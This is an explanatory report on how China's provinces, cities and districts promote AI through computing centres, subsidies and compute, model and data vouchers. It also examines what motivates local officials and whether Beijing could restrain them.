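# Local governments as promoters of AI in China, and whether Beijing can restrain them

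## How authority over AI and investment is divided between Beijing and local governments

China's local governments are among the country's most active promoters of artificial intelligence. Provinces, cities and urban districts subsidise AI companies, pay part of what firms spend on rented computing, buy stakes in start-ups through state-backed funds and build data centres. The Communist Party's national leadership and the central government in Beijing (together, "the centre") also want AI to grow, but central officials have warned local governments against copying one another's projects and installing machines that stand idle. These warnings raise the larger question of whether the centre could restrain local governments if it ever wanted to slow AI development itself, not just cut waste.

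Beijing picks senior officials and sets the goals, while local governments spend most of the public money. This division of authority predates AI, and Beijing's ability to restrain local governments' promotion of AI depends largely on it.

### Compute and the centres that supply it

Compute is the processing capacity that developers use to train and run AI models. Training a model means passing huge amounts of text, images or other data through it and adjusting its internal numbers until it performs well. For a large model, this is one long job on thousands of chips, which must sit close together because they exchange data constantly. Running a finished model, called inference, consists of many small jobs, one for each user question, and operators can spread them over many sites. An intelligent computing centre is a data centre fitted with AI chips that can handle both training and inference,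 while an ordinary data centre uses general-purpose processors to store files and run websites.

Chinese officials count compute in petaflops, or P. One P is a quadrillion calculations a second, about what an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip from 2022, delivers at the precision usual in training. The science and technology bureau of Siming district in Xiamen, a coastal city in Fujian province, built an intelligent computing centre with the local branch of China Mobile, a state telecoms company. The Fujian Provincial Government (2026) put the centre's capacity, including machines it draws on from elsewhere, at over 2,200 P (equivalent to a couple of thousand H100s), out of 2,660 P of public compute in the whole city.

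Shanghai's dispatch platform, which matches firms that need compute with sites that have some to spare, reaches 140,000 P, according to a magazine report republished in Fudan University's *Advancing AI as a “Nascent Industry”* (2026). That total combines different kinds of hardware at scattered sites, which a developer cannot use like a single machine to train one model. The companies that build China's most capable models mostly use large clusters that they own or rent from the big cloud companies, so closing a district's computing centre would not necessarily harm them.

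### Levels of government and who appoints whom

Mainland China has 31 province-level governments. Four of them are cities: Shanghai, Tianjin, Chongqing and Beijing municipality. The rest are divided into about 330 prefecture-level units, most of them also cities. Counties and urban districts, close to 3,000 in all, form the next level down. Townships are the lowest level and matter little for AI. Many cities and provinces also run development zones, which are areas reserved for industry and managed by a special committee. Zone managers often recruit companies, prepare sites and handle permits, although a zone is not a separate level of government. A company choosing a site may therefore deal with them before it deals with the city government.

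Each level of government has a parallel Party committee, whose secretary outranks the governor or mayor. According to Asia Society's *Decoding Chinese Politics*, the provincial Party standing committee generally works out what a central directive means for the province, and the provincial government carries it out and checks the results. Provincial Party leaders therefore make a good deal of policy by interpreting central directives.

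Appointments follow the same hierarchy, with the centre choosing provincial leaders, provinces choosing city leaders, and cities usually choosing county and district leaders. Kostka and Yu (2015), who traced the careers of 898 city Party secretaries, note that city leaders are the first group down the hierarchy whom provincial personnel departments select instead of the centre. One exception that matters for AI is that the centre has the final say on top posts in fifteen large cities, including Hangzhou, Shenzhen and Guangzhou, which rank between ordinary cities and provinces.

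The centre can remove a governor, but it does not normally choose the head of a district that is building a surplus computing centre. An instruction to stop has to pass through the province and the city, whose leaders may like the project. The centre also does not always use its power over provincial posts to install outsiders. Bulman, a political scientist at Johns Hopkins University, found that it tolerates many locally rooted leaders in provinces that are complicated to govern, including important ones, because it relies on those leaders' knowledge. In a crisis it sends in loyalists, though in a balanced way.

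### Who pays

In 2025 local governments spent 24.4 trillion yuan (about $3.4 trillion) through the general public budget, the main, largely tax-funded government budget. That was 85% of all such spending in the country, according to the Ministry of Finance's *Report on the Execution of the Central and Local Budgets for 2025* (2026). Local governments raised only 12.2 trillion yuan of the money themselves. They received 10.2 trillion in transfers from the centre and covered the rest from reserves, other budgets and 800 billion yuan of borrowing. The local share of spending was 84% between January and October 2026, according to ministry figures in *财政部：今年1—10月全国一般公共预算收入195671亿元* (2026), a report by the state broadcaster's 央视新闻. Local spending grew by 0.2% over those ten months, and the centre's own spending grew by 5.4%.

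The central government pays for nearly all defence and foreign affairs. Local governments pay the larger share of spending on education, health care and social security, and also on science, technology and support for industry, according to *China's 2026 budget prioritizes technology, reveals stretched public finances* (2026) by MERICS, a German research institute. So when the central government declares AI a national priority, much of the public money that follows comes from local governments.

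The centre and local governments share most of the large taxes. They split value-added tax evenly, and the centre takes 60% of income tax from companies and individuals. A profitable firm therefore brings revenue to the local government where it pays tax, which is one reason officials compete for firms. Corporate income tax revenue rose by 5.9% in the first ten months of 2026, and the business reporter 陈 (2026), in *逼近20万亿元！详解前10月全国财政数据*, credited part of the rise to demand for AI compute and advanced memory chips.

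Land sales used to cover much of the gap between what local governments collected and what they spent. The state owns urban land, and local governments sell developers the right to use it for a fixed number of years. These sales brought in 8.7 trillion yuan in 2021, the peak year. In the first ten months of 2026 they brought in 1.85 trillion, 25.8% less than a year earlier. Some provinces have turned to selling or leasing out state property instead. Chongqing raised 198.4 billion yuan this way in 2025, according to Caixin Global's *China's Local Fiscal Recovery Hides Scramble to Plug Budget Holes* (2026), and Jilin, a northeastern province with a far smaller economy, raised 110.9 billion.

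The national legislature also sets a ceiling on local government debt. The official total was within that ceiling at the end of 2025, at 54.8 trillion yuan. More than two thirds of it was special-purpose debt, which is meant to pay for particular projects. The centre allowed 4.4 trillion yuan of new special-purpose bonds in 2025 and the same amount in 2026. The official total excludes most of the debt of local financing vehicles, which are companies that local governments own and use to borrow and build on their behalf. These companies became common because the law long kept local governments from borrowing directly. The centre has been replacing some of this "hidden debt" with official bonds, including 2 trillion yuan in 2025, and has punished officials who took on more. The Ministry of Finance nevertheless told the legislature in March 2026 that new hidden debts were still appearing, and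 that some local governments still offered unauthorised tax breaks and subsidies to attract investment "despite repeated prohibitions".

The 10 trillion yuan that Beijing transfers to local governments each year gives it a great deal of leverage in principle, but much of the money pays for basic services. In Guangxi, a poorer southern region, basic livelihoods, public wages and the running of government offices took nearly 40% of spending in 2025, according to Caixin Global. Beijing would struggle to withhold transfers from such a region over an unneeded data centre without also hurting teachers and patients.

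### What the central agencies can approve or forbid

Four central bodies come up again and again in AI policy, and none of them controls the whole field.

The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the central planning agency, has the widest reach. It coordinates national AI policy, reviews large investment projects and checks provincial plans against the national one. It has less direct control over individual data centres. A project that uses public money needs formal approval, usually from the level of government that is paying. Most privately funded projects need only a filing with the local development and reform commission. Big energy users must also pass an energy review, which provincial authorities usually conduct.

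The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), which oversees industry and telecoms, licenses companies that sell data-centre and cloud services and writes technical standards. It can therefore keep an operator out of the market, but it has no general veto over construction. In the summer of 2026 its officials promised a tiered national layout of computing capacity and closer monitoring of existing capacity, according to 央视新闻's *信息量密集！围绕人工智能 多部门最新部署* (2026). The ministry set itself these tasks, and they gave it no new legal powers.

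The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, decides which generative AI services may open to the public. Providers must register first, and the CAC can have a service taken offline. A company that trains a model for research or internal use does not need to register it. Local cyberspace offices do part of the registration work. In April 2026, Shanghai's office announced seven more registrations, bringing the city's total to 157.

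The central government created the National Data Administration in 2023 and placed it under the NDRC. The agency plans the national computing network and writes rules for using and trading data, but it controls few permits.

Funding matters as much as permits, and the key body for funding is the Ministry of Finance, which distributes the quotas for local bonds. In 2025 the ministry loosened its control slightly by letting some areas issue special-purpose bonds as soon as the province had approved the projects.

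Most central agencies have counterparts in provinces and cities. These answer both to the ministry above them and to local leaders, who control their budgets and most of their posts. The *Shanghai Regulations on Promoting the Development of Artificial Intelligence Industry* (2022, English version from Sidley) put the local cyberspace department in charge of online content and the market supervision department in charge of standards and product quality. They also require several other departments, from finance to national security, to draw up measures that promote the industry.

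### How national goals become local programmes

A national goal usually starts as a signal from top leaders. In April 2025 Xi Jinping, the Party's general secretary, led a session on AI of the Politburo, the Party's top policy body. According to the official summary, Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), he urged faster progress in chips and software, overall planning of computing infrastructure, and support through tax policy and government purchasing. He also spoke of "unprecedented risks" and called for monitoring and emergency response systems.

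Four months later the State Council (2025), China's cabinet, issued the "AI Plus" plan to every ministry and province-level government. The plan aims to spread AI through six fields: science, industry, consumption, public welfare, governance and international cooperation. Smart devices and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf) are to reach a penetration rate above 70% by 2027 and above 90% by 2030. The plan contains no method for measuring this rate, no budget and no quota for any province. The State Council put the NDRC in charge of coordination and told all regions to "tailor implementation to local conditions".

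Ministries then wrote versions for their own sectors. The plan for manufacturing, translated in CSET's *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative*, includes selecting 1,000 benchmark enterprises. Provinces and cities wrote their own versions too, but many had begun promoting AI before the national plan. China Daily (2025) reported in June 2025, more than two months before AI Plus came out, that Zhejiang province had published 27 measures to support AI and that its cities were adapting the theme to their own strengths. Wenzhou chose digital security and Taizhou chose robotics. In July, Shanghai announced 600 million yuan of vouchers for rented compute, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai to expand AI application by subsidizing computing power, LLMs, and more* (2025). Local governments often act on early hints rather than wait for an order from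 the centre, and a national plan then gives official backing to work already under way.

The 15th Five-Year Plan, which the legislature approved in March 2026, runs to 2030. It mentions AI 52 times, up from six in the previous plan, according to the economist Martin Chorzempa in DigiChina's *Technology in China’s 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), a Stanford University forum. The plan both encourages and restrains the expansion of computing capacity. In EUCLERA's English translation, *15th Five-Year Plan*, it promises faster construction of national computing hubs and support for "moderately expanding" capacity in suitable regions, all under coordinated planning and "orderly development". Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, in the same forum, read the wording about order as an attempt to regain central control over where capacity is built, after local governments had raced to build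 data centres with little regard for demand or the power supply.

Provinces must submit their five-year plans to the NDRC, which checks that they fit the national plan, and provinces in turn guide the plans of cities and counties. How strictly the plans bind local governments depends on the type of target. For binding targets, in areas such as public services, the environment and security, the central government divides up and assigns responsibility. Targets for industrial development are indicative, which means governments need only create favourable conditions for meeting them. Most goals for AI growth are of this type, so a city breaks no rule by missing or exceeding them.

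Central officials want localities to specialise. In July 2026 Wang Ruomeng, an NDRC official, listed differentiated regional development among the AI priorities up to 2030, according to 每日经济新闻's *国家发展改革委披露人工智能产业“十五五”五大工作思路* (2026). Yet ministries also support local AI initiatives. The NDRC co-hosts Shanghai's annual AI conference, and MIIT backed an AI pilot zone in the city's Pudong district.

### Local AI bureaus

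Since 2025 some local governments have set up AI bureaus. Wenzhou, a city in Zhejiang, opened its Artificial Intelligence Bureau on 3 September 2025, at a meeting where officials also presented a citywide AI plan (GMT8 Press, *Wenzhou City officially established the City Artificial Intelligence Bureau*, 2025). The bureau drafts and carries out the city's AI plans and coordinates the building of compute, data and algorithm infrastructure (Xinhua, 2025). Zhuhai, in Guangdong province, opened its own bureau in December. Yicai Global's *Zhuhai Sets Up China's First Local Government Bureau for AI Development* counts it as the country's first, since Wenzhou's bureau also manages data.

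Haizhu, a district of Guangzhou with nearly 8,000 AI-related companies, opened an AI bureau the same month. Its staff are meant to attract leading firms and find places for companies to test products in fields such as fashion design and connected cars. The district also presented a plan that day for a computing centre linked to satellites, with a first phase of about 100 P. By July 2026 Shunde, a district of Foshan, had opened a more specialised bureau for embodied AI, meaning robots and other machines that act in the physical world, according to 科技日报's *“人工智能局”相继挂牌，在下一盘什么棋？* (2026).

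An industry representative quoted by Xinhua expected the bureaus to help with safety, ethics and privacy too. But the duties Xinhua listed for the bureaus in Wenzhou, Zhuhai and Haizhu were limited to planning, coordinating and bringing in business.

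## What rewards local officials for promoting AI

A mayor may approve a computing centre or a subsidy for a robotics company to impress the provincial leaders who decide on his next post, or to show his superiors that he takes a national priority seriously. He may also want the company's taxes and the lift that construction gives to the city's GDP figures. Or he may fear being asked why the next city has an AI industry and his does not.

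Distinguishing between these motives helps in judging whether Beijing can restrain local governments. If the centre lost interest in AI, officials would soon be unable to prove their loyalty with AI projects, but local governments would still collect tax from AI companies. Accounts of Chinese local government often group the motives together as "incentives" or attribute everything to the hope of promotion.

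### Promotion

The best-known theory of what drives Chinese local officials is the promotion tournament, in which officials at the same level compete for a small number of higher posts. Their superiors compare them on measurable results, above all economic growth. The theory can explain AI projects only if officials expect AI to improve those results, or if superiors now also compare them on AI itself.

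The main early evidence came from *Political turnover and economic performance* (Li and Zhou, 2005), which classified the career outcomes of top provincial leaders between 1979 and 1995 as promotion, transfer at the same level or end of career. Leaders whose provinces did better economically were more likely to be promoted and less likely to lose their posts. This is a correlation, which could also have arisen if, for example, the centre sent people it already favoured to provinces with good prospects.

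Other researchers have had trouble replicating the pattern. Pang, Keng and Zhang (2023) list ten tests in *Does Performance Competition Impact China's Leadership Behaviour*, including the one by Li and Zhou. Three showed a significant link between promotion and economic results, five showed none, and two showed a link only among county leaders. Some tests covered several levels of government, so there are fourteen results in all.

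| Posts studied | Results showing a significant link | Results showing none |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the Party's Central Committee | 0 | 1 |
| Provincial leaders | 2 | 4 |
| Leaders of prefecture-level cities | 1 | 4 |
| County leaders | 2 | 0 |

Different periods and definitions of promotion explain some of the disagreement, but probably not all. Two of the provincial tests that found nothing covered almost exactly the same years as Li and Zhou. The county results agree, but both cover 1999 to 2007, so they are not fully independent.

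Shih, Adolph and Liu (2012), in *Getting Ahead in the Communist Party*, built a database of the careers of Central Committee members, who include most of the country's important officials, and estimated which factors were associated with higher rank. They found no evidence that strong economic growth had brought higher rank at any Party congress of the reform era. Ties to particular top leaders, education and the revenue a province collected did matter.

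The revenue result complicates the usual contrast between performance and connections. It suggests that the centre did reward a kind of performance, but cared more about revenue than growth. A provincial leader might therefore gain more from an AI company that pays a lot of tax than from a faster-growing one that has negotiated its taxes away.

*Does Performance Matter* (Landry, Lü and Duan, 2018) compared provinces, cities and counties, and found that economic results were linked to promotion only in counties. Pang and colleagues suggest this is because superiors do not yet know whether a junior official is competent, so they learn something from his results. By the time an official is a candidate to run a province, his competence is less in doubt, and the centre has other concerns, such as factional loyalty and social control.

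The strongest evidence for the promotion tournament therefore comes from a level of government where Beijing does not appoint the officials. AI projects have reached that level too. Dong'e, a county in Shandong province, once planned a computing centre costing 1.5 billion yuan (about $210 million), according to *全国500座智算中心* (赛格大道, 2026), a column on the business site Huxiu.

Pang and colleagues also ran their own test, which measured officials' effort instead of their careers. They argue that even if growth does win promotions, officials may not work for it, because they can also get ahead through personal ties, displays of allegiance or bribes. The study followed the Party secretaries of prefecture-level cities from 2000 to 2015. For the earlier years it measured effort by the share of each city's budget spent on infrastructure, and for the later years by how much the city's financing vehicles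 raised relative to the local economy.

Pang and colleagues found no significant difference in infrastructure spending between officials close to the cut-off for promotion and those far ahead or far behind. If the tournament drives officials, those close to the cut-off should try hardest, since those far ahead can relax and those far behind may give up. The number of openings per candidate made no significant difference either. Some of the estimates are imprecise, so the study could have missed a moderate effect, and infrastructure spending is only one sign of effort. But the results fit what many officials told the researchers in interviews, that good performance helps but has never been the only route to promotion.

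Most of this evidence predates Xi Jinping, who took over the Party in late 2012. None of the ten earlier tests extends past 2014, and Pang and colleagues' data end in 2015. All of them measure performance by GDP or government revenue, not by AI companies attracted or computing capacity built. The claim that backing AI gets officials promoted is therefore an inference from research on growth, whose findings conflict. The claim is most plausible for leaders of counties and urban districts and least plausible for provincial leaders.

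### Revenue and counted growth

Even officials who never expect to be promoted need revenue for their budgets. Local governments need their share of company taxes even more now that land sales have collapsed, and they also have growth targets to meet.

Ling Chen, a political economist at Johns Hopkins University, argues in *China's Economic Involution* that the central government itself drives much of the over-investment it complains about. It judges local governments by targets for growth in GDP, exports and industrial output. Property once supplied 20% to 30% of the country's GDP and a large part of local revenue, so when the housing market crashed, local officials lost their easiest way of meeting the targets. They turned mainly to expanding industry with subsidies, loans and tax breaks. The heaviest subsidies go to industries that the central government encourages, including AI, electric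 cars and wind power, which is why so many places build the same things.

In Chen's account, the process then reinforces itself. Too many companies enter the favoured industry and cut prices to survive, so profits and workers' incomes fall. Households that have already lost money on property spend even less. Growth weakens, but local officials still have a target to meet, so they give industry more support. Chinese speakers call this kind of competition, in which everyone spends more and nobody gains, *neijuan*, or involution.

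Chen examines property and electric cars in detail but mentions AI only in her list of subsidised industries. AI may not follow the same course, since some of the demand for computing is very strong. Alibaba's chief executive, quoted by 赛格大道, said that hardly any of the AI chips in the company's cloud servers were idle, even as many local centres stood largely unused. But Chen's argument about officials does not depend on the product. A city with debts and a growth target has reason to want an AI industry, whether or not it helps the mayor get promoted.

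Targets also give officials a reason to care more about the reported figure than about what it measures. Chen describes Levdeo, an electric car company in Changle County, Shandong, that had borrowed more than 1 billion yuan from a company owned by the local government. When the government later cut off the money, Levdeo's owner publicly accused the county Party secretary of forcing him to report 7 billion yuan of output when the true figure was 2.5 billion. In several provinces, businesses have bought other companies' export data and used it to claim subsidies, and local officials ignored this because the numbers made them look good.

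Computing centres allow a milder version of this. Building one adds to a city's output in the year of construction, whether or not customers ever turn up. A centre with few customers earns little, however, and so pays little tax. The wish for revenue can explain why a city courts a profitable AI company, but the wish for higher recorded growth better explains a computing centre that nobody has asked for.

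A November 2026 editorial in the business outlet Yicai, *以市场化机制解决算力供给结构性矛盾*, gave a similar diagnosis. It blamed the rush to build computing centres mainly on the "distorted incentives" of some local governments, for which a new centre means retained earnings, a share of taxes and a contribution to GDP. According to the editorial, commercial operators know that AI chips go out of date quickly, and many write off the cost fast. Local government companies, by contrast, have tended to borrow and build as if computing were mature infrastructure that earns a steady rent, and have bought chips without checking what customers needed. This argument would explain why a project that a private investor would reject can still look sound to a city, but the editorial gives no data on particular cities.

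### Proof of loyalty

Provincial governments have adopted the centre's AI goals almost word for word. The outlines of the 31 provincial five-year plans for 2026 to 2030 mention AI more than 1,400 times, according to People's Daily's *China's 31 Provinces to Advance Differentiated AI Development* (2026). That is about 45 mentions per province, compared with 52 in the national plan. Twenty-three provinces plan to improve their computing infrastructure, 17 to work on models and algorithms, and 27 to build high-quality datasets. Eighteen organise their measures under the same six headings as the State Council's AI Plus plan.

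Mentioning AI in a plan doesn't commit a province to spending money on it, so these counts show what provincial leaders want to be seen supporting, not how much they will spend. Cities look less uniform, and by one count most did not single out AI. Yicai's urban research institute found AI in the five-year plans of 119 of the country's 293 cities, 赛格大道 reports. AI ranked fourteenth among the industries counted, far behind the "low-altitude economy" of drones and light aircraft, which 257 cities named.

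*Decoding China's Industrial Policies* (Fang, Li and Lu, 2025) is the largest study of whether cities follow the centre. It collected more than 3 million documents issued by central, provincial and city governments between 2000 and 2022. It then used large language models to find about 770,000 industrial policies and record which industries each one targeted, which tools it used and how officials were supposed to carry it out. Because language models sometimes make things up, particularly when they work through long documents, the study required them to quote the relevant passages, checked that those passages existed, and combined the answers of several models for the most important tasks. It also checked a random sample by hand.

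Fang and colleagues then tested whether cities chose the same industries as the provincial and central governments. Cities followed their province's choices more closely than the centre's, as expected given that provinces appoint most city leaders. The link with the centre was mostly too weak to distinguish from chance until 2013, and became clearly positive afterwards. Fang and colleagues treat 2013 as the turning point towards greater central control of industrial policy.

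Some cities followed more closely than others:

- Cities in provinces with many other cities, whose leaders face more rivals for promotion, kept closer to the choices of the province and the centre.
- Cities whose leaders shared a hometown, a college or a former workplace with provincial leaders kept less close.
- Richer cities were more independent.
- In the year when a city got a new Party secretary or mayor, its choices moved towards those of the governments above it.

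These findings make sense if officials use industrial policy to show loyalty, since a newcomer with many rivals and no friends in the provincial capital has the most reason to show it. The first finding also gives some support to a version of the promotion tournament in which officials compete by following instructions as well as by producing growth. But poorer cities may instead follow the centre because they need its money or lack the staff to work out their own strategy. Fang and colleagues call their findings descriptive, since they did not isolate what caused governments to adopt their policies. Their data also end in 2022, before most of the current AI programmes began.

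Cities have more freedom over methods. In the same data, city governments adopted newer tools such as industrial funds sooner than the central government did, and richer cities adopted them first. A city can therefore follow the national choice of industry and still compete hard over what it offers companies.

This evidence gives some reason to think Beijing can restrain local promotion of AI. Officials who back AI to please the centre should lose interest if the centre clearly changes its mind, and since 2013 they have apparently paid closer attention to what the centre wants. But those who back it for revenue or growth would still have reason to continue.

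### Fear of falling behind other cities

Cities also copy one another. Fang and colleagues found that cities in the same province had come to support more similar lists of industries. The causes include pressure from higher levels of government, competition for the same companies and imitation of successful neighbours.

Imitation has often worked badly. For each industry, Fang and colleagues ranked cities by how early they began to support it. Supportive policies brought in new companies and capital, but cities that joined late attracted less capital and smaller companies. Company revenues and profits rose in the pioneer cities, but rose less or fell in the late ones. The latecomers were less likely to choose industries that suited them, and they relied more on simple tools such as subsidies and cheap land. Part of the problem may also be that the market was already crowded when they arrived.

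Officials may keep promoting AI despite such poor results partly because copying their neighbours is safe. If a mayor does what nearby cities are doing and the project fails, many other mayors will have failed too, but if he stays out and the industry succeeds nearby, he has to explain his decision alone. Yicai's editorial describes local governments scrambling for an "entry ticket" to AI, which suggests they are driven more by fear of being left out than by expected profit.

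The industrial policy documents that Fang and colleagues studied offer some indirect evidence that fear motivates officials. Penalties appear in 30% of the policies and rewards in only 13%. Just 2% explicitly allow for mistakes by officials trying something new. Fear is a plausible motive but hard to document. These figures don't measure it, and they cover all industries, not only AI.

A simple game shows how competition between cities can lead both of them to pay too much. The numbers are invented. An AI company is choosing between two cities. Its presence would be worth 10 to either of them, and a subsidy costs 3. If neither city offers a subsidy, each has an even chance of getting the company, which is worth 5 on average. If only one offers, it gets the company and is left with 7 after paying, while the other gets nothing. If both offer, the chances are even again, but each has spent 3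 and is left with 2. (This assumes that both spend the money in advance, for instance by preparing a site.)

| A city's result | The other city offers nothing | The other city subsidises |
|---|---|---|
| It offers nothing | 5 | 0 |
| It subsidises | 7 | 2 |

Each city does better by subsidising, whatever the other does. It gets 7 instead of 5 if the other offers nothing, and 2 instead of 0 if the other subsidises. Both therefore subsidise and end up with 2 each, when they could have had 5 each by holding back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. This can happen even when both cities understand the situation. Even if they agreed to stop, each would gain by breaking the agreement.

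The result holds for any subsidy that costs less than 5. A subsidy always raises a city's chance of getting the company by 50 percentage points, either from 50% to 100% or from zero to 50%. Since the company is worth 10 to the city, that increase is worth 5.

But an official makes the decision, and his costs differ from the city's. Suppose a mayor expects to move on before the debts fall due, so he counts only a third of the cost. He will count a subsidy of 12 as 4 and approve it, although the city would lose money even if it won the company.

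Fear of blame can also lead a mayor to do whatever he expects his neighbour to do. Suppose that the subsidy costs 6, that the mayor bears all of it, and that he would lose 4 in blame if the company went elsewhere because he offered nothing while his neighbour subsidised. If the neighbour holds back, the mayor gets 5 by holding back too and only 4 by subsidising. If the neighbour subsidises, the mayor can expect to lose 1 by subsidising as well and 4 by doing nothing. Both cities may therefore hold back or both may subsidise, and either situation can last. A credible sign that others are stopping could have a large effect on officials whose main motive is avoiding blame, but it would have much less effect on officials in the first version of the game, who gain by subsidising whatever their neighbours do.

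In the game, the company exists and is equally large wherever it goes, so the two cities together waste 6 and the country gets no more AI than it would have had anyway. A real subsidy might let a company hire more engineers, rent more computing or open at all, in which case some of the money speeds up AI development. Fang and colleagues found that supportive policies increased the number of new companies in a city. But that number can rise both when companies move from other cities and when companies open that would not otherwise have existed, so the finding does not show how much of the competition produces additional AI.

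### How superiors score officials

The strength of these motives depends partly on what superiors record when they assess an official. According to 赛格大道, local governments score computing projects by the money invested, the number of racks, the petaflops installed and how much of the plan they have completed. Companies that use computing care about things such as the cost of running a model and the reliability of the machines. On this view, an unused centre can count as a complete success for the officials who built it.

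The column also offers a plausible explanation for this. Beijing wants China to be able to supply its own computing power despite foreign restrictions on chips. Local officials cannot easily show that ability to a visiting superior, but they can point to a computing centre's price, size and opening ceremony. However, 赛格大道 does not cite a scoring document from any province or city, so the claim that officials get formal credit for racks and petaflops remains unproven.

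Fang and colleagues studied industrial policy more generally. Of the policies they identified, 48% set targets, but only 13% mentioned performance indicators for officials (18% for city governments). As an industry matured in a city, the city government tended to set more specific targets and to include the results more often in officials' assessments. If AI follows this pattern, its weight in formal assessments should grow over the next few years, particularly in the cities that began early. Formal indicators aren't the only incentive, since a project that isn't scored can still impress a provincial leader.

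In 2026 the Party ran a campaign to give officials a "correct view of political achievements". Political achievements are the results officials claim credit for, and the Party's complaint is that officials chase showy, short-term ones. Xi had made a similar complaint in July 2025, when he asked whether every province really had to develop AI, computing and electric cars. Such a campaign could make ribbon-cuttings less appealing to officials or make wasteful projects riskier for their careers. It would do less to reduce local governments' need for revenue, and little to ease the pressure of growth targets unless superiors also stopped comparing cities by growth. Chen thinks the centre is unlikely to give up these targets in the short or medium term.

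## Subsidies and vouchers for computing and models

Many local governments pay part of what AI firms spend on compute, models and data, usually through credits called vouchers. These subsidies speed up AI only if they lead to activity that would not have happened without them, and much of the activity they appear to produce might have happened anyway.

Suppose a city pays half of a firm's 4 million yuan compute bill. If the firm would have rented only 3 million yuan of compute on its own, the city has spent 2 million yuan for 1 million yuan of acceleration, meaning compute the firm would not otherwise have rented. If the firm would have rented the full 4 million anyway, the payment is a windfall that raises its profit without changing how much compute it uses. If the firm ran the same jobs in another city and moved to collect the subsidy, the result is relocation. The new city gains a company,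 but China has no more AI than before unless the firm works better there.

If the centre banned these subsidies, AI development would slow only to the extent that they had caused acceleration.

### How a compute voucher works

A compute voucher is often a refund. Beijing E-Town, a development zone in Beijing municipality, sets aside 100 million yuan a year (about $14 million) for compute vouchers. Beijing E-Town's *经开区2026年上半年“算力券”办事指南* (2026) sets out the procedure for compute used in the first half of 2026:

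1. The applicant must operate inside the zone, have fixed premises and have no serious penalties or criminal record from the past three years.
2. It rents AI chips from a supplier with which it has no ownership or other close ties. Only the charge for the chips counts, not storage, networking or security.
3. It pays the bill and keeps the contract, invoices, bank records and the supplier's statement of what it used.
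4. It applies online between 31 August and 20 September. Officials and outside experts review the application, and an independent auditor checks the accounts.
5. The zone publishes the names of the successful applicants. If nobody objects, it refunds up to 30% of the bill, with a limit of 20 million yuan per firm per year.

The rule against related suppliers stops a corporate group from renting chips to itself at an inflated price and claiming part of it back. E-Town has also tightened its checks. Its March guide for the previous half-year provided for expert review but no independent audit (Beijing E-Town, 2026). But a start-up that rented chips in January could not even apply for its refund until the end of August, so the scheme does little for a firm that cannot pay the bill upfront.

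Shenzhen's "training voucher" works more like a coupon. According to the Shenzhen Science and Technology Innovation Bureau's *深圳市科技创新局2025年度第二批深圳市训力券申请指南* (2025), a customer that spends at least 500,000 yuan a year on compute can use it to cover up to 50% of a contract, or 60% if the customer is a firm less than a year old. According to the bureau's 2026 redemption guide, the customer gives the voucher to the supplier as part payment, and the supplier redeems it with the city after providing the service, so it is the supplier who waits for the subsidy.

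Only suppliers on the city's list can accept the vouchers. Under the bureau's 2025 guide, they need a legal presence in Shenzhen, a telecoms licence, at least 300 P of capacity and a system that logs customers' use. Other places also direct the spending towards local suppliers. Customers in Hohhot, the capital of Inner Mongolia, buy compute through a local dispatch platform, according to China Daily's *Financial support to boost Hohhot's computing and AI industries* (2025). Vouchers can therefore help a city fill its own computing centres as well as support its AI firms.

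A subsidy's cap often matters more than its advertised percentage. With a 50% subsidy, a firm with a 4 million yuan bill receives 2 million yuan if the cap is 10 million, but 1 million yuan, or 25% of its bill, if the cap is 1 million.

The cap also determines how much the firm pays for additional compute. With a 10 million yuan cap, the firm pays half price until its total bill reaches 20 million. With a 1 million yuan cap, the subsidy runs out once the bill reaches 2 million, so a firm already spending 4 million would pay full price for any extra compute, as it would without a voucher. The 1 million it receives is then a windfall, unless the firm was short of cash and can now afford to expand.

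### Model and data vouchers

A model voucher pays part of the cost of using another company's AI model. The customer may pay per use over the internet or install a copy on its own machines. Beijing E-Town's *2026年上半年人工智能“模型券”办事指南* (2026) offers up to 50% of the cost, capped at 5 million yuan a year. It excludes hardware and labour, and customers may not resell the service. The model must be registered with the CAC, so E-Town relies on a central agency's list to decide which models it can subsidise. The Shenzhen Bureau of Industry and Information Technology also requires a CAC-registered model but offers only 30%, normally up to 1 million yuan.

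In July 2026 E-Town opened a platform that deducts the subsidy immediately each time a company uses an AI model. JD Cloud, the cloud arm of the retailer JD.com, brings together commercial and open models on the platform. Beijing E-Town (2026) put the maximum subsidy at 65%, on top of discounts for collective purchasing, and said it would also speed up its compute vouchers.

An instant discount is more likely than a refund to accelerate AI use, because the customer sees the lower price when deciding how much to use. The discount can also encourage use that is worth less than it costs. For example, a firm that pays 0.35 yuan for model use priced at 1 yuan has reason to run jobs that are worth only 0.40 yuan to it.

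In August, E-Town followed the platform with a policy package for the "token economy", according to the Beijing municipal government's *Beijing E-Town unveils city's first token economy policy package* (2026). Tokens are the small pieces of text or other data that models process, and suppliers usually charge by the token.

Data vouchers, which some cities call corpus vouchers, cover part of the price of data for building AI systems. Sample forms from the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *关于组织2026年度上海市“模塑申城”工程相关补贴申报工作的通知* (2026) list medical papers and CT scans as examples of such data. Shanghai pays up to 30% of the contract, capped at 5 million yuan.

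The Shenzhen municipal government rejects applicants for its own corpus vouchers if they pay no tax in the city and have no fixed office, no locally insured staff and no real business there. This is a weak guard against branches that exist only to collect subsidies, because an application is invalid only if all four conditions hold. A branch with a small office and one insured employee would pass this test.

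### What different places offer

Local governments run compute voucher schemes, which the central government has encouraged. After a meeting in December 2023, the NDRC included vouchers in its guidance for a national programme to build computing hubs in western China, according to *From Vouchers to Visas*, an article from the Foreign Policy Research Institute, an American think tank. Local governments have since set very different terms for the vouchers.

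| Place | Share of a compute bill | Limit per firm per year | Money for compute vouchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shanghai (2025) | Up to 30% from the city; up to 100% for one year with a district's help | No general limit | 600 million yuan |
| Shenzhen (2025) | Up to 50%, or 60% for new firms | 10 million yuan | 500 million yuan a year |
| Beijing E-Town (2026) | Up to 30% | 20 million yuan | 100 million yuan a year |
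| Jiangxi province (2026) | Up to 20% | 1 million yuan | Varies by year |

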